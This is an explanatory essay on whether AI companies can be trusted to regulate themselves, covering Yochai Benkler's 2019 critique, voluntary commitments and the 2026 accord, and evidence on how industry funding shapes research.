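# Should the AI industry be trusted to regulate itself? Benkler's critique and the case against voluntary governance

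## What counts as self-regulation in AI?

In self-regulation, companies write, check and enforce the rules for their own conduct, alone or together. Doctors, lawyers, advertisers and film studios have long worked under some version of it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers the ethical principles that technology companies began to publish in the late 2010s, the joint bodies they founded to share good practice, and the internal policies that makers of the most powerful models use to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, an early critic, warned in *Nature* in 2019 that technology companies were shaping the research, ethics and law by which society would judge AI. Defenders reply that the companies know the technology best and can revise their rules faster than a legislature can. The two sides often misunderstand each other because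 the term covers very different arrangements.

### Who writes, who checks, who punishes

Campbell (1999), in *Self-Regulation and the Media*, a law-review article on broadcasting, films, advertising and video games, defines each word of the term separately. "Self" can mean a single company but more commonly means a group of companies acting through something like a trade association. "Regulation" has three components: defining the rules, starting actions against violators, and deciding whether a violation took place and what the sanction should be. *Designing self- and co-regulation initiatives*, a paper on the UK government's website, divides regulation into standard setting, monitoring and enforcing. That division suits AI better because finding out whether a model is dangerous is a large job in itself, separate from enforcement.

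Self-regulation comes in degrees, because an industry can take on one of these tasks and leave the others to the state. Describing those degrees requires three more terms.

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Which companies count depends on the state of the technology and on how the definition is worded. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 applied to models more powerful than any then released. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, record that when eight more companies signed that September, the threshold became each company's own best model, which brought in firms well behind the leaders.

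A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, the policy might bar its release until the developer has built stronger safeguards. The developer chooses the dangers, sets the levels, runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached a given level.

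A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. The Network Advertising Initiative, an association of online advertising companies, is close to a pure SRO. According to *Will industry self-regulation be privacy's way forward?*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the initiative's 2013 code provided for annual reviews of members, continuous technical monitoring, a complaints channel and a sanctions procedure.

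| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks compliance | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's safety framework | The company | The company, sometimes with an outside tester of its choice | Nobody outside the company |
| Joint industry code | Several companies or their association | Usually each company for itself | At most the association, by criticism or expulsion |
| SRO | The SRO | The SRO's own staff | The SRO, by the sanctions in its code |
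| Supervised SRO | The SRO, within limits that an agency sets | The SRO, with the agency watching it | The SRO, with the agency able to step in |
| Statute | The legislature, often with an agency filling in detail | An agency, or auditors whom the law requires | An agency or a court |

*Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) divides any regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences, which gives a quick test for placing a scheme in this table. Under a statute all four are separate and public, whereas under a safety framework the same company is both regulator and target and chooses what consequences to impose on itself.

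Real schemes can fit more than one row. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded and later opened to charities and academics, has published tenets and worked on best practices, so it belongs with the joint codes and falls well short of an SRO. The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary document on controls and audits, combines the first two rows. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories are to meet regularly to settle common standards, while each company works with an external auditor and reports to a committee of its own board. The accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

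### Soft law is the wider category

Many scholars prefer the term "soft law". Most later writers adopt the definition in Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which covers instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. These include professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct, certification schemes and statements of principle. They also include what Marchant calls "process soft law", such as an oversight system inside a company's board of directors. The signatories of the 2026 accord promised to set up such a system, among other things.

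Soft law and self-regulation overlap, but they are not the same. A company's published AI principles are both. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is soft law because no one has to follow it, but it is not self-regulation because a government agency wrote it. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that fines its members practises self-regulation, but its rules are closer to hard law because breaking them carries a penalty. The distinction matters when someone cites the success of a government-written standard as evidence that industry can govern itself, or the failure of a company's ethics board as evidence against standards in general.

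Parties outside a company can also help enforce soft law. Marchant lists insurers that make a risk programme a condition of cover, funders and journals that require compliance with a code, business partners that demand a certificate, and governments that act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Each of these depends on the outside party having a reason to act, and in 2019 Marchant was mostly describing what such parties could do for AI, not what they were doing.

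### Three senses of "voluntary"

Almost every instrument in this debate is called "voluntary", but the word can refer to three different freedoms. A company may be free to decide whether to join, to decide what the rule means, or to disobey it without penalty. A scheme can grant any one of these freedoms without the others.

An advertising company did not have to join the Network Advertising Initiative, but a member that broke the code faced a sanctions procedure. The 2023 White House commitments were also voluntary, but they set no penalty for a breach. Wang and colleagues found that the wording was often so vague that it gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, and they had to turn eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. The researchers point out that under such terms a company can stay away, sign and do nothing, carry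 out part of what it promised, or comply in ways that no outsider can verify.

The law slightly limits the third freedom, the freedom to disobey. A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive claims about AI without any AI-specific statute. But a vague promise is hard to prove false, so a company that is free to interpret its own promises can more easily break them without penalty.

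### Why a voluntary government review is something else

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses the word "voluntary" for a framework designed by the government. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to design a framework under which developers may submit new models to the government before release. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' capabilities in cyberattack and defence, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model meets the designation, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and work with the government on choosing those partners. The order states that nothing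 in the section on this framework authorizes a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

This is plainly not self-regulation when measured against the three tasks, because the government both writes the test and applies it. A company can decide whether to take part but has no say over where the threshold falls. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order voluntary in form but stresses the institutional machinery it builds, including the NSA's classified benchmarks. Developers may also be less free to decline than the order's text suggests, because they know the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government took export-control action amid concerns about the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models.

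BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) most directly distinguishes review from accountability. Review lets government and industry exchange information and identify risks. Accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation, and a way to judge whether a company's conduct matches its commitments. On this reading, the executive order creates neither a full regulatory regime nor a safe harbour (legal protection for a company that meets a stated standard), and does nothing to encourage independent industry self-regulation.

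BBB National Programs has a stake in the argument because it runs self-regulatory programmes. The IAPP article describes the Better Business Bureau, the business-standards network that BBB National Programs takes its initials from, as practising both self-regulation and co-regulation. The co-regulation takes place through a programme on advertising to children that operates under a federal children's privacy statute. This conflict of interest doesn't undermine the distinction, which anyone can check against the text of the order. But when the organisation also claims that independent self-regulation is what will help companies manage AI risk, it is in effect recommending its own line of work, so that claim needs support from other sources.

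### What "high-stakes" covers

The meaning of "high-stakes AI" has changed during the debate. Around 2019 it mostly meant software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* names criminal justice, health care, financial services and education among the fields where companies' interests might conflict with society's. It lists biased algorithms, privacy violations and injuries from self-driving vehicles among the concerns. By 2026 the phrase more often referred to cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) acting outside anyone's control. The 2026 accord calls on companies to watch for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that their models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways.

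Only the emphasis changed. Marchant's 2019 list of AI risks already ranged from biased algorithms to "existential risks from future super-intelligence", and the 2023 commitments covered weapons, cyber capabilities and societal risks in a single clause on testing. The older worries remain, since companies still use algorithms to make decisions about people.

But the two kinds of stakes call for different rules. If a lender's software unfairly refuses someone a loan, there is an identifiable victim, who may be able to complain or sue under laws that predate AI. A biological attack would harm people who never dealt with the developer, and no later penalty could make up for the loss. Before a model's release, much of the evidence about its dangers is also held inside the company or, under the June order, in a classified government test. An arrangement that works tolerably for credit scoring may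 therefore be little evidence that a developer can be left to judge how useful its own model would be to an attacker.

### From principles to the accord

The first wave of self-regulation consisted of principles. In 2016 the engineering society IEEE launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems that grew to include more than 250 experts and fourteen planned standards. In 2017 a conference convened by the Future of Life Institute at Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI research. Google announced seven principles in June 2018, and Microsoft and IBM also published theirs. Governments mostly encouraged this. In April 2018 the European Commission issued an AI strategy without new regulatory measures, which disappointed many members of the European Parliament. The same month, the UK House of Lords recommended an ethical code rather than AI-specific law, though it allowed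 that the code might later become the basis of a statute. Researchers at Arizona State University counted 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, and Tech Monitor reported that about 90% of them dated from 2017 to 2019, the period in which Benkler issued his warning.

From 2023, companies made their promises to governments, and these promises covered the most powerful models. Fifteen companies made the White House commitments that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also founded an industry body for frontier AI. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, counts both this body and the companies' own principles as self-regulation. Companies made a further set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Binding laws began to appear in the same period, most prominently the European Union's AI Act. In the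 United States, the Biden administration's executive order on AI imposed some mandatory requirements, but the government later rescinded the order and left the voluntary commitments in place.

The third phase began in 2026 with the June order on voluntary review. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the accord, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 4 October the president put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Task force members met the signatories on 3 December and agreed the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is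 to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

### The question in dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that AI companies should have no rules of their own. Wong, who wants democratic oversight, grants that self-regulation can be quick and inventive and can give governments technical expertise. Marchant, who thinks soft law is unavoidable for now, calls it a second-best solution and says its main weakness is that it can't be enforced. Campbell concluded that self-regulation in the media rarely lived up to the claims made for it but had sometimes been a useful supplement to government regulation.

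The disagreement is over whether industry rules for high-stakes AI can work without binding public law that settles which companies the rules cover, what the rules mean, and what happens to a company that breaks them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Senate Commerce Testimony on Privacy and Self-Regulation* reports that Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State, told a US Senate committee that the threat of government regulation spurs companies to regulate themselves. He said self-regulation declined after the 1990s once that threat stopped being credible. If Swire is right, even self-regulation that seemed to succeed on its own may have depended on government power. A defender of industry leadership can answer that reputation, customers, insurers and the companies' own fear of catastrophe will have the same effect.

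## What did Yochai Benkler argue?

Writing or enforcing a rule for an AI system requires first finding out what the system does to people and judging whether that is acceptable. Yochai Benkler objected that companies had begun to influence this earlier stage. In 2019 he was a director of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society. He had become known for *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), a book on how people make things such as free software together without a firm or a market to organise them.

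In *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI*, a one-page column in *Nature*, Benkler (2019) claimed that "industry has mobilized to shape the science, morality and laws of artificial intelligence". Google had taken the opposite view that January, in a white paper arguing that existing rules and self-regulation would be enough "in the vast majority of instances". WIRED reported this in an article that the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted as *TECH COMPANIES SHAPING THE RULES GOVERNING AI*.

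### From market failure to research

Benkler wrote mainly about software that makes or guides decisions about people, in fields such as medicine, lending, policing and advertising. Such software learns from records of past decisions, so it can repeat past discrimination, and outsiders cannot easily see that it does. He argued that if a company designs it for profit alone, the result will necessarily diverge from the public interest.

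He gave three reasons, all standard in economics. The company knows far more than its customers about how the system works (an information asymmetry). It also has more bargaining power, since a social network's users can accept its terms or leave but can't renegotiate them. And some of the harms fall on people outside the transaction (externalities). Benkler pointed to YouTube's recommendations, which critics blamed for spreading anti-vaccine conspiracy theories, and to Facebook, which the US housing department had charged with enabling discrimination through its targeted advertising. He compared such harms to a factory's emissions.

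Market failure is a common argument for regulation. Benkler linked it to the question of who should pay for research by treating research as a check on the market. The public learns about the harms of technology from academics, governments and civil-society groups that study its effects on society. A company that helps choose what they study therefore gains some influence over whether anyone discovers a harm and whether legislators have grounds to act. This can happen without anyone falsifying results, because some questions get funded and others don't.

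Benkler's argument assumes only that profit and the public interest sometimes conflict, and that a company would rather not have those conflicts studied. It therefore holds even if, as companies would say, they do not design for profit alone. Benkler himself noted their claim that they work to make their products socially responsible. His conclusion was milder than his headline, since he held that companies must help find out which worries are real and which safeguards work, but must not direct the inquiry.

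### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at academic institutions. NSF (2019) announced, in a call for proposals, a programme on fairness in AI that it would fund jointly with Amazon. It expected to make six to nine awards, totalling $7.6 million, for projects of up to three years.

Benkler put that sum at 0.03% of Amazon's research and development spending in 2018. Amazon reported spending about $28.8 billion that year on "technology and content", the line in its accounts closest to a research budget. The $7.6 million is 0.026% of that, which rounds to Benkler's figure. But his figure overstates what Amazon paid, because part of the $7.6 million was NSF's own money. NSF and Amazon each pledged up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and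 Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. If they split the first round evenly, Amazon paid roughly 0.013% of one year's spending. This strengthens Benkler's point that NSF had lent a company the legitimacy of its selection process for a trivial sum.

NSF had anticipated the objection. Amazon could not take part in the reviews or observe them, and would see only summary figures, such as the number of proposals. Researchers had to publish their results promptly and release their source code under an open licence. Amazon's scientists could advise a project only if the people running it agreed.

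Benkler acknowledged that Amazon would have no say in the peer review, but argued that it kept contractual, technical and organisational means of promoting the projects that suited it. The programme's terms support the contractual part of his claim. Besides the NSF grant, each project was to have a separate agreement with Amazon, which could require reports in its own format, phone calls, meetings and site visits. Amazon and NSF would also each get a royalty-free licence to any inventions. But Benkler gave no example of Amazon using these powers to steer anyone, and could hardly have done so, since the programme had not yet received its first proposals.

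The call for proposals better supports his worry about framing. NSF expected each project's leader to have computer science expertise, required "computational innovation", and described the goal as trustworthy systems that are "readily accepted and deployed". A sociologist who wanted to know whether the police should use face recognition at all would have struggled to fit that description. Still, there is no evidence that Amazon chose the wording, and NSF's computing directorate, one of the two behind the programme, might well have written much the same call without Amazon.

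NSF continued the partnership. When it announced the 2021 awards, it argued that working with industry can help researchers answer crucial questions about fairness, and that testing ideas in real systems keeps the work relevant. It has since archived the programme. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the listed award budgets exclude Amazon's contribution, so the list does not show how much of a given project the company paid for.

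### Facebook's gift to Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years to the Technical University of Munich for a new institute on the ethics of AI. Quiñonero Candela (2019), who announced it for the company in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, called the institute independent and also said Facebook would help to "offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals".

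Christoph Lütge, the professor of business ethics who was to lead the institute, defended its independence in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said written statements left it free to spend the money on any research. He added that no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board and that the institute was looking for other backers. It would hire doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, he said, so it would be under less pressure to win a second grant from the same donor.

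The Technical University of Munich's *Facebook supports research at TUM* likewise described the money as coming "without further specifications". Bavaria's science ministry said in a paper of the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, that the donor could not influence the content of the research. But the ministry did not have the text of the contract and cited what the university had told it.

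Benkler reported the university's assurances but thought the risk and the appearance of undue influence remained too great, because the gift was large, came from a single source and bore directly on the donor's interests. In his view, a university gives up its central role when it takes a firm's money to study the moral and legal implications of practices at the core of that firm's business. This objection would apply even if Facebook never contacted the institute again, so no contract term can fully resolve it.

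Lütge's best reply was that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", even if one doubts the company's motives (Times Higher Education, *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*, 2019). He saw nothing wrong with Facebook improving its reputation if the research made algorithms fairer. But nobody can observe what the same researchers would have studied with public money, and an institute that avoided awkward subjects could still publish plenty of useful work. Benkler's column has no data on whether company money changes what researchers study or find.

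### Google's ethics board and the European expert group

Google's ethics board is the weakest of the four cases because it didn't last long enough to shape any research or law. Google announced the outside advisory council on AI in late March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees and academics objected to some of its members. The episode does show that a company can create and abolish its own ethical overseer as it pleases, though here the pressure to abolish it came from critics.

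Benkler's European case is more detailed because a participant described it. The European Commission had appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which it published on 8 April 2019. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, or 26 with lobbying associations included, which is half the group. The group also had four experts in ethics and ten members from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

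Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the ethicists. He said the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger said the industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. The final version describes "concerns" and "tensions" to be weighed. In slides dated 19 March, shortly before publication, Metzinger (2019) wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

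Metzinger called this "ethics washing", meaning that companies organise ethical debates to delay or prevent regulation. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a member of the group and head of DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft, rejected the charge. In the article that the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted, she said that the group's work had been balanced and not tilted toward industry, and that Europe had to avoid the risks of misuse without stopping innovation. Microsoft had praised the choice of "concerns" over "red lines" in a public comment on the December draft, but this doesn't prove that the company caused the change.

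Metzinger was a disappointed drafter, so corroboration of his account matters. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who also sat in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term was removed. The Commission made outside checking harder by refusing a request for the experts' declarations of independence, which it said contained personal data, according to the press report *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*.

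Other details fit the story of industry dominance less well. One of the two people who drafted the red lines worked for a company. A section on long-term risks, such as systems that become independent of human control, was also removed, and Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if it stayed. Floridi had been due to sit on Google's board, but Dignum had warned universities about ethics washing that February. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, blamed "overconfident experts" as well as the lobbyists for the group's refusal to take artificial consciousness seriously.

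Metzinger also had a higher opinion of the guidelines than the phrase "ethics washing" suggests. In the op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them lukewarm and deliberately vague, yet "the best in the world on the subject". Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes him as praising their legal grounding in European fundamental values but regretting that they had lost substance on long-term risks and concrete applications.

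Benkler used the episode to argue that governments should not hand policy frameworks to panels that industry dominates. Industry held half the seats, so "dominates" is a strong word, but a bloc of that size can get a phrase removed from a compromise text without a majority. The loss was not permanent, since the EU's AI Act later prohibited some practices outright, including social scoring.

### Remedies and concessions

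Benkler wanted governments to use the leverage they already had. Several countries had passed or were planning laws that threatened technology companies with large fines or their executives with personal liability, which gave the companies a reason to cooperate. (Swire's remark about the threat of regulation relies on the same mechanism.) He wrote that governments should demand that companies share data in properly protected databases, open to publicly funded researchers who are insulated from the companies. They should also strictly limit industry's participation in policy panels. Public money should pay for the organisations that try to make AI fair and useful to society, and their work should be peer reviewed and "transparent to civil society", a phrase the Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI* quotes from the column. Benkler also wanted society to demand more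 public investment in independent research.

Access to data is probably the most important of these proposals, because publicly funded researchers are not independent if they still need a company's permission to see its data. Magnus Rattray, who directed the University of Manchester's Data Science Institute, told the conference covered by Times Higher Education that he would prefer technology companies to pay tax and governments to fund such centres. But he found it hard to imagine a national AI institute that did not work with business, given how much data companies hold. Benkler did not say who would decide which researchers get access, how to protect personal data and trade secrets, or how many industry seats on a panel would be too many.

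Benkler conceded that companies' input is "essential" and that they have the data and expertise needed to design fairness into their systems. He also allowed that the new zeal for regulation might be an overreaction, since without reliable research, anxiety about technology is no better a guide to policy than utopianism was. He was therefore not advocating the strictest possible rules.

### The column's reach

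Benkler wrote about who frames the research and who drafts the principles. He did not propose an AI statute, a licensing scheme or a new agency, and he did not test whether companies keep their voluntary commitments; the White House commitments came four years later. He came closest to discussing enforcement in a comment to WIRED the same month, which the Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI* reproduces. He said government had to rediscover its purpose as "an indispensable counterweight to industry power". Neither the column nor the comment addresses safety frameworks or the 2026 accord, so applying his argument to them is a later interpretation.

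The column also doesn't discuss catastrophic risk. Benkler's concern about framing still applies, since a frontier developer that chooses which dangers to test for has more control over the evidence than Amazon had over NSF's grants. His main remedy needs more adapting, because researchers can look for discrimination in a protected database of past loan decisions, but they have to test a model itself to learn whether it would help someone build a weapon. Sometimes they have to switch off its safeguards, and the results may be too dangerous to publish. Those conditions make it hard to provide the peer review and openness to civil society that Benkler relied on to keep researchers honest.

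## Does company money distort the research that rules rest on?

A company could exert the influence Benkler feared in four ways. It can fund some questions and not others, withhold data or models a study needs, hire the people who would otherwise do the study, or bias the results of work it sponsors. The best measurements of this influence come from medicine, because researchers have run thousands of drug trials on similar questions and disclosed who paid for them. Studies of company influence on AI research have mostly counted financial ties between researchers and companies. Such a tie shows that a company had an opportunity to influence the work, but not that it did.

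### Sponsored drug trials

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Cochrane found that sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often than the others and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

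The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks of randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which drug). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed the bias.

Companies may simply sponsor better drugs, and a pooled comparison cannot rule that out. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, was the sole funder of fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve of them. It did better in one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole data set, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

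Most of that gap arose after the trials were over, because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The gap narrowed when Oostrom included unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to publish only trials that had been registered in advance. Other norms were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

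Some figures in this literature are weaker evidence of distortion than they appear. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of trials funded partly by industry. Since both groups had industry money, these figures don't show what independent trials would have found.

The drug evidence is a good reason to expect bias when AI companies sponsor tests of their own products, but it is a poor guide to how large that bias would be. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, whereas anyone who can pay for access can test a released AI model, so outsiders can catch a flattering claim about a released model much more cheaply. Before release, they can't check it unless the developer lets them in. AI also has no equivalent of the trial registry. A developer that ran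 twenty safety tests and published only the twelve that went well would mislead its readers without falsifying anything, and nobody outside would know about the other eight. Much AI research is also closer to basic science than to a drug trial, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* warns that less is known about the effects of industry funding on basic science.

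### Who pays AI researchers

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, the best-known count of ties between AI academics and technology companies, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for money from fourteen companies. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 52% had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some point in their careers. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 out of 33 (58%) had received one. When past jobs and student fellowships were included, 32 of the 33 had ties to the companies.

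People remember the last figure, but it counts a single internship the same as a decade of grants. The percentages also leave out professors whose funding was unknown, who made up 44% of the total for direct grants. If professors who list their funders are more likely to have had company money, the true shares are lower. The study's tables also show that 58% of all AI professors with known funding had taken company money, which undercuts the idea that companies singled out ethicists rather than funding AI research in general.

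Abdalla and Abdalla argue that researchers who need grants will drift towards questions that funders like, whether or not anyone intends it. They do not claim to have found biased work or an intention to bias it. Their argument is plausible, but counting grants can't test it.

A newer and much larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), examined the funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, while public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022, the last year of data. Company-funded papers were cited more, with a median of 86 citations against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding.

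The ten per cent figure understates industry's role, because acknowledgements record grants and not salaries. A paper written entirely by Google's employees may list no funder. In 2020, 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one author from industry, up from 22% in 2000. Industry therefore influences the field more through the people it employs than through its grants to universities, which were Benkler's main concern.

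### The choice of questions

Tobacco is the clearest historical case of funders steering which questions get studied. Cigarette makers set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that most of the money went to research unrelated to smoking's effects on health. Those choosing the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and funded work that might link lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds.

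The public knows this because lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release their documents. No comparable archive exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not allege a plan. Their counts are stronger evidence than the tobacco analogy, which they admit to choosing partly for the gut reaction it provokes. They also grant that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

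The best recent evidence on research topics concerns social media, whose recommendation systems are of the kind Benkler criticised. In the preprint *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had worked for or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or published with their employees, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. Only 20% of the articles disclosed such a tie.

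The researchers then sorted the articles by subject. Ties to industry were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation, much of it experiments on false headlines, and rare in work on how the platforms themselves behave. Three other subjects, including mental health, showed no clear difference. This pattern is consistent with company money drawing attention towards users' choices and away from product design, and it is the closest anyone has come to measuring Benkler's mechanism. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed what researchers studied or just supported people who already had suitable interests. They also didn't test whether researchers with ties reached findings more favourable to companies on the same question.

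Their estimate that only one article in five was free of industry ties at every stage deserves less weight, because it applies a rate calculated from 82 peer reviewers who had agreed to be named to hundreds who were anonymous. The finding about editors is firmer. Academic editors with recent industry ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles mentioned those ties. Such ties are hard to avoid, and two of the four authors declare that they belong to a research centre that has taken money and computing credits from Microsoft.

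### An insider's account from MIT

Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made a much stronger accusation in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions, and that universities had lent it credibility. The companies could accept voluntary principles, or mild laws requiring technical fixes for bias, but they opposed laws that banned or sharply limited a product. Research on making an algorithm fairer suited them because it assumed that someone would use the algorithm.

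The group's head was Joichi Ito, then director of the Media Lab. He helped to run a $27 million fund for AI ethics, based at the Media Lab and at Benkler's Berkman Klein Center. Most of the money came from two technology investors, Reid Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar, and the fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. (Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as the article discloses.)

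Ochigame's best evidence concerns a California bill that expanded the use of software to predict which defendants could safely be released before trial. The Media Lab researchers had concluded that courts should not use such tools. In late 2018 the Partnership on AI, which the lab belonged to, drafted a statement that instead set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. Ito complained privately that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but he kept the lab in the Partnership even after his researchers urged him to leave.

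Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, did not respond to requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. The article does include some points in the Partnership's defence. Its director had told Congress that it was a resource for policymakers, and after criticism its staff amended the statement to add that many experts thought nobody should be jailed on a risk score alone. None of the Partnership's major companies sold the software in question, so they had little money directly at stake. Ito also wrote that Suleyman had meant the group to be more than "white washing".

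Ochigame quotes emails, which makes the account of the statement credible, but gives no count to support the broader claim that most well-funded work on AI ethics served the industry's agenda. Ochigame was also a party to the dispute, having urged Ito to leave the Partnership and volunteered with a group that campaigned against the software. The episode is good evidence that a joint body can dilute its academic members' conclusions, much as Metzinger described in Brussels, but it doesn't show that anyone's research findings changed.

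### People and computing power

Industry was already drawing many AI researchers away from universities when Benkler wrote. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies also hired professors away at eight times the 2006 rate. They built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, compared with 11% in 2010. These figures are dated because they predate ChatGPT, but they show that the shift came before the current boom.

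A researcher who joins a company gains access to systems that universities can't match but gives up some control over what to publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers and required those working on certain sensitive topics to consult its policy and public relations staff. Employment doesn't always silence researchers, though. In 2018 Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, and Joy Buolamwini of MIT showed that commercial face recognition systems, including Microsoft's, made more errors on women and on people with darker skin. They could test the systems by feeding them photographs because the systems were on sale.

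### What became of Benkler's remedies

Benkler wanted governments to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers. The European Union has gone furthest towards this. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, and the detailed rules took effect in October 2025. National regulators vet the researchers, a role Benkler had left unassigned. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The duty depends on a service's size and type, so a developer does not have to give researchers access to a model just because the model is powerful.

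Public computing has grown more slowly. Canada has run a national computing service for researchers for over a decade, but in the early 2020s it could meet only about 20% of the demand for the chips used for AI. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began piloting a national AI research resource in 2024, with contributions from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Researchers can get computing power through the pilot without asking a company for a grant, but the programme relies partly on companies' willingness to contribute.

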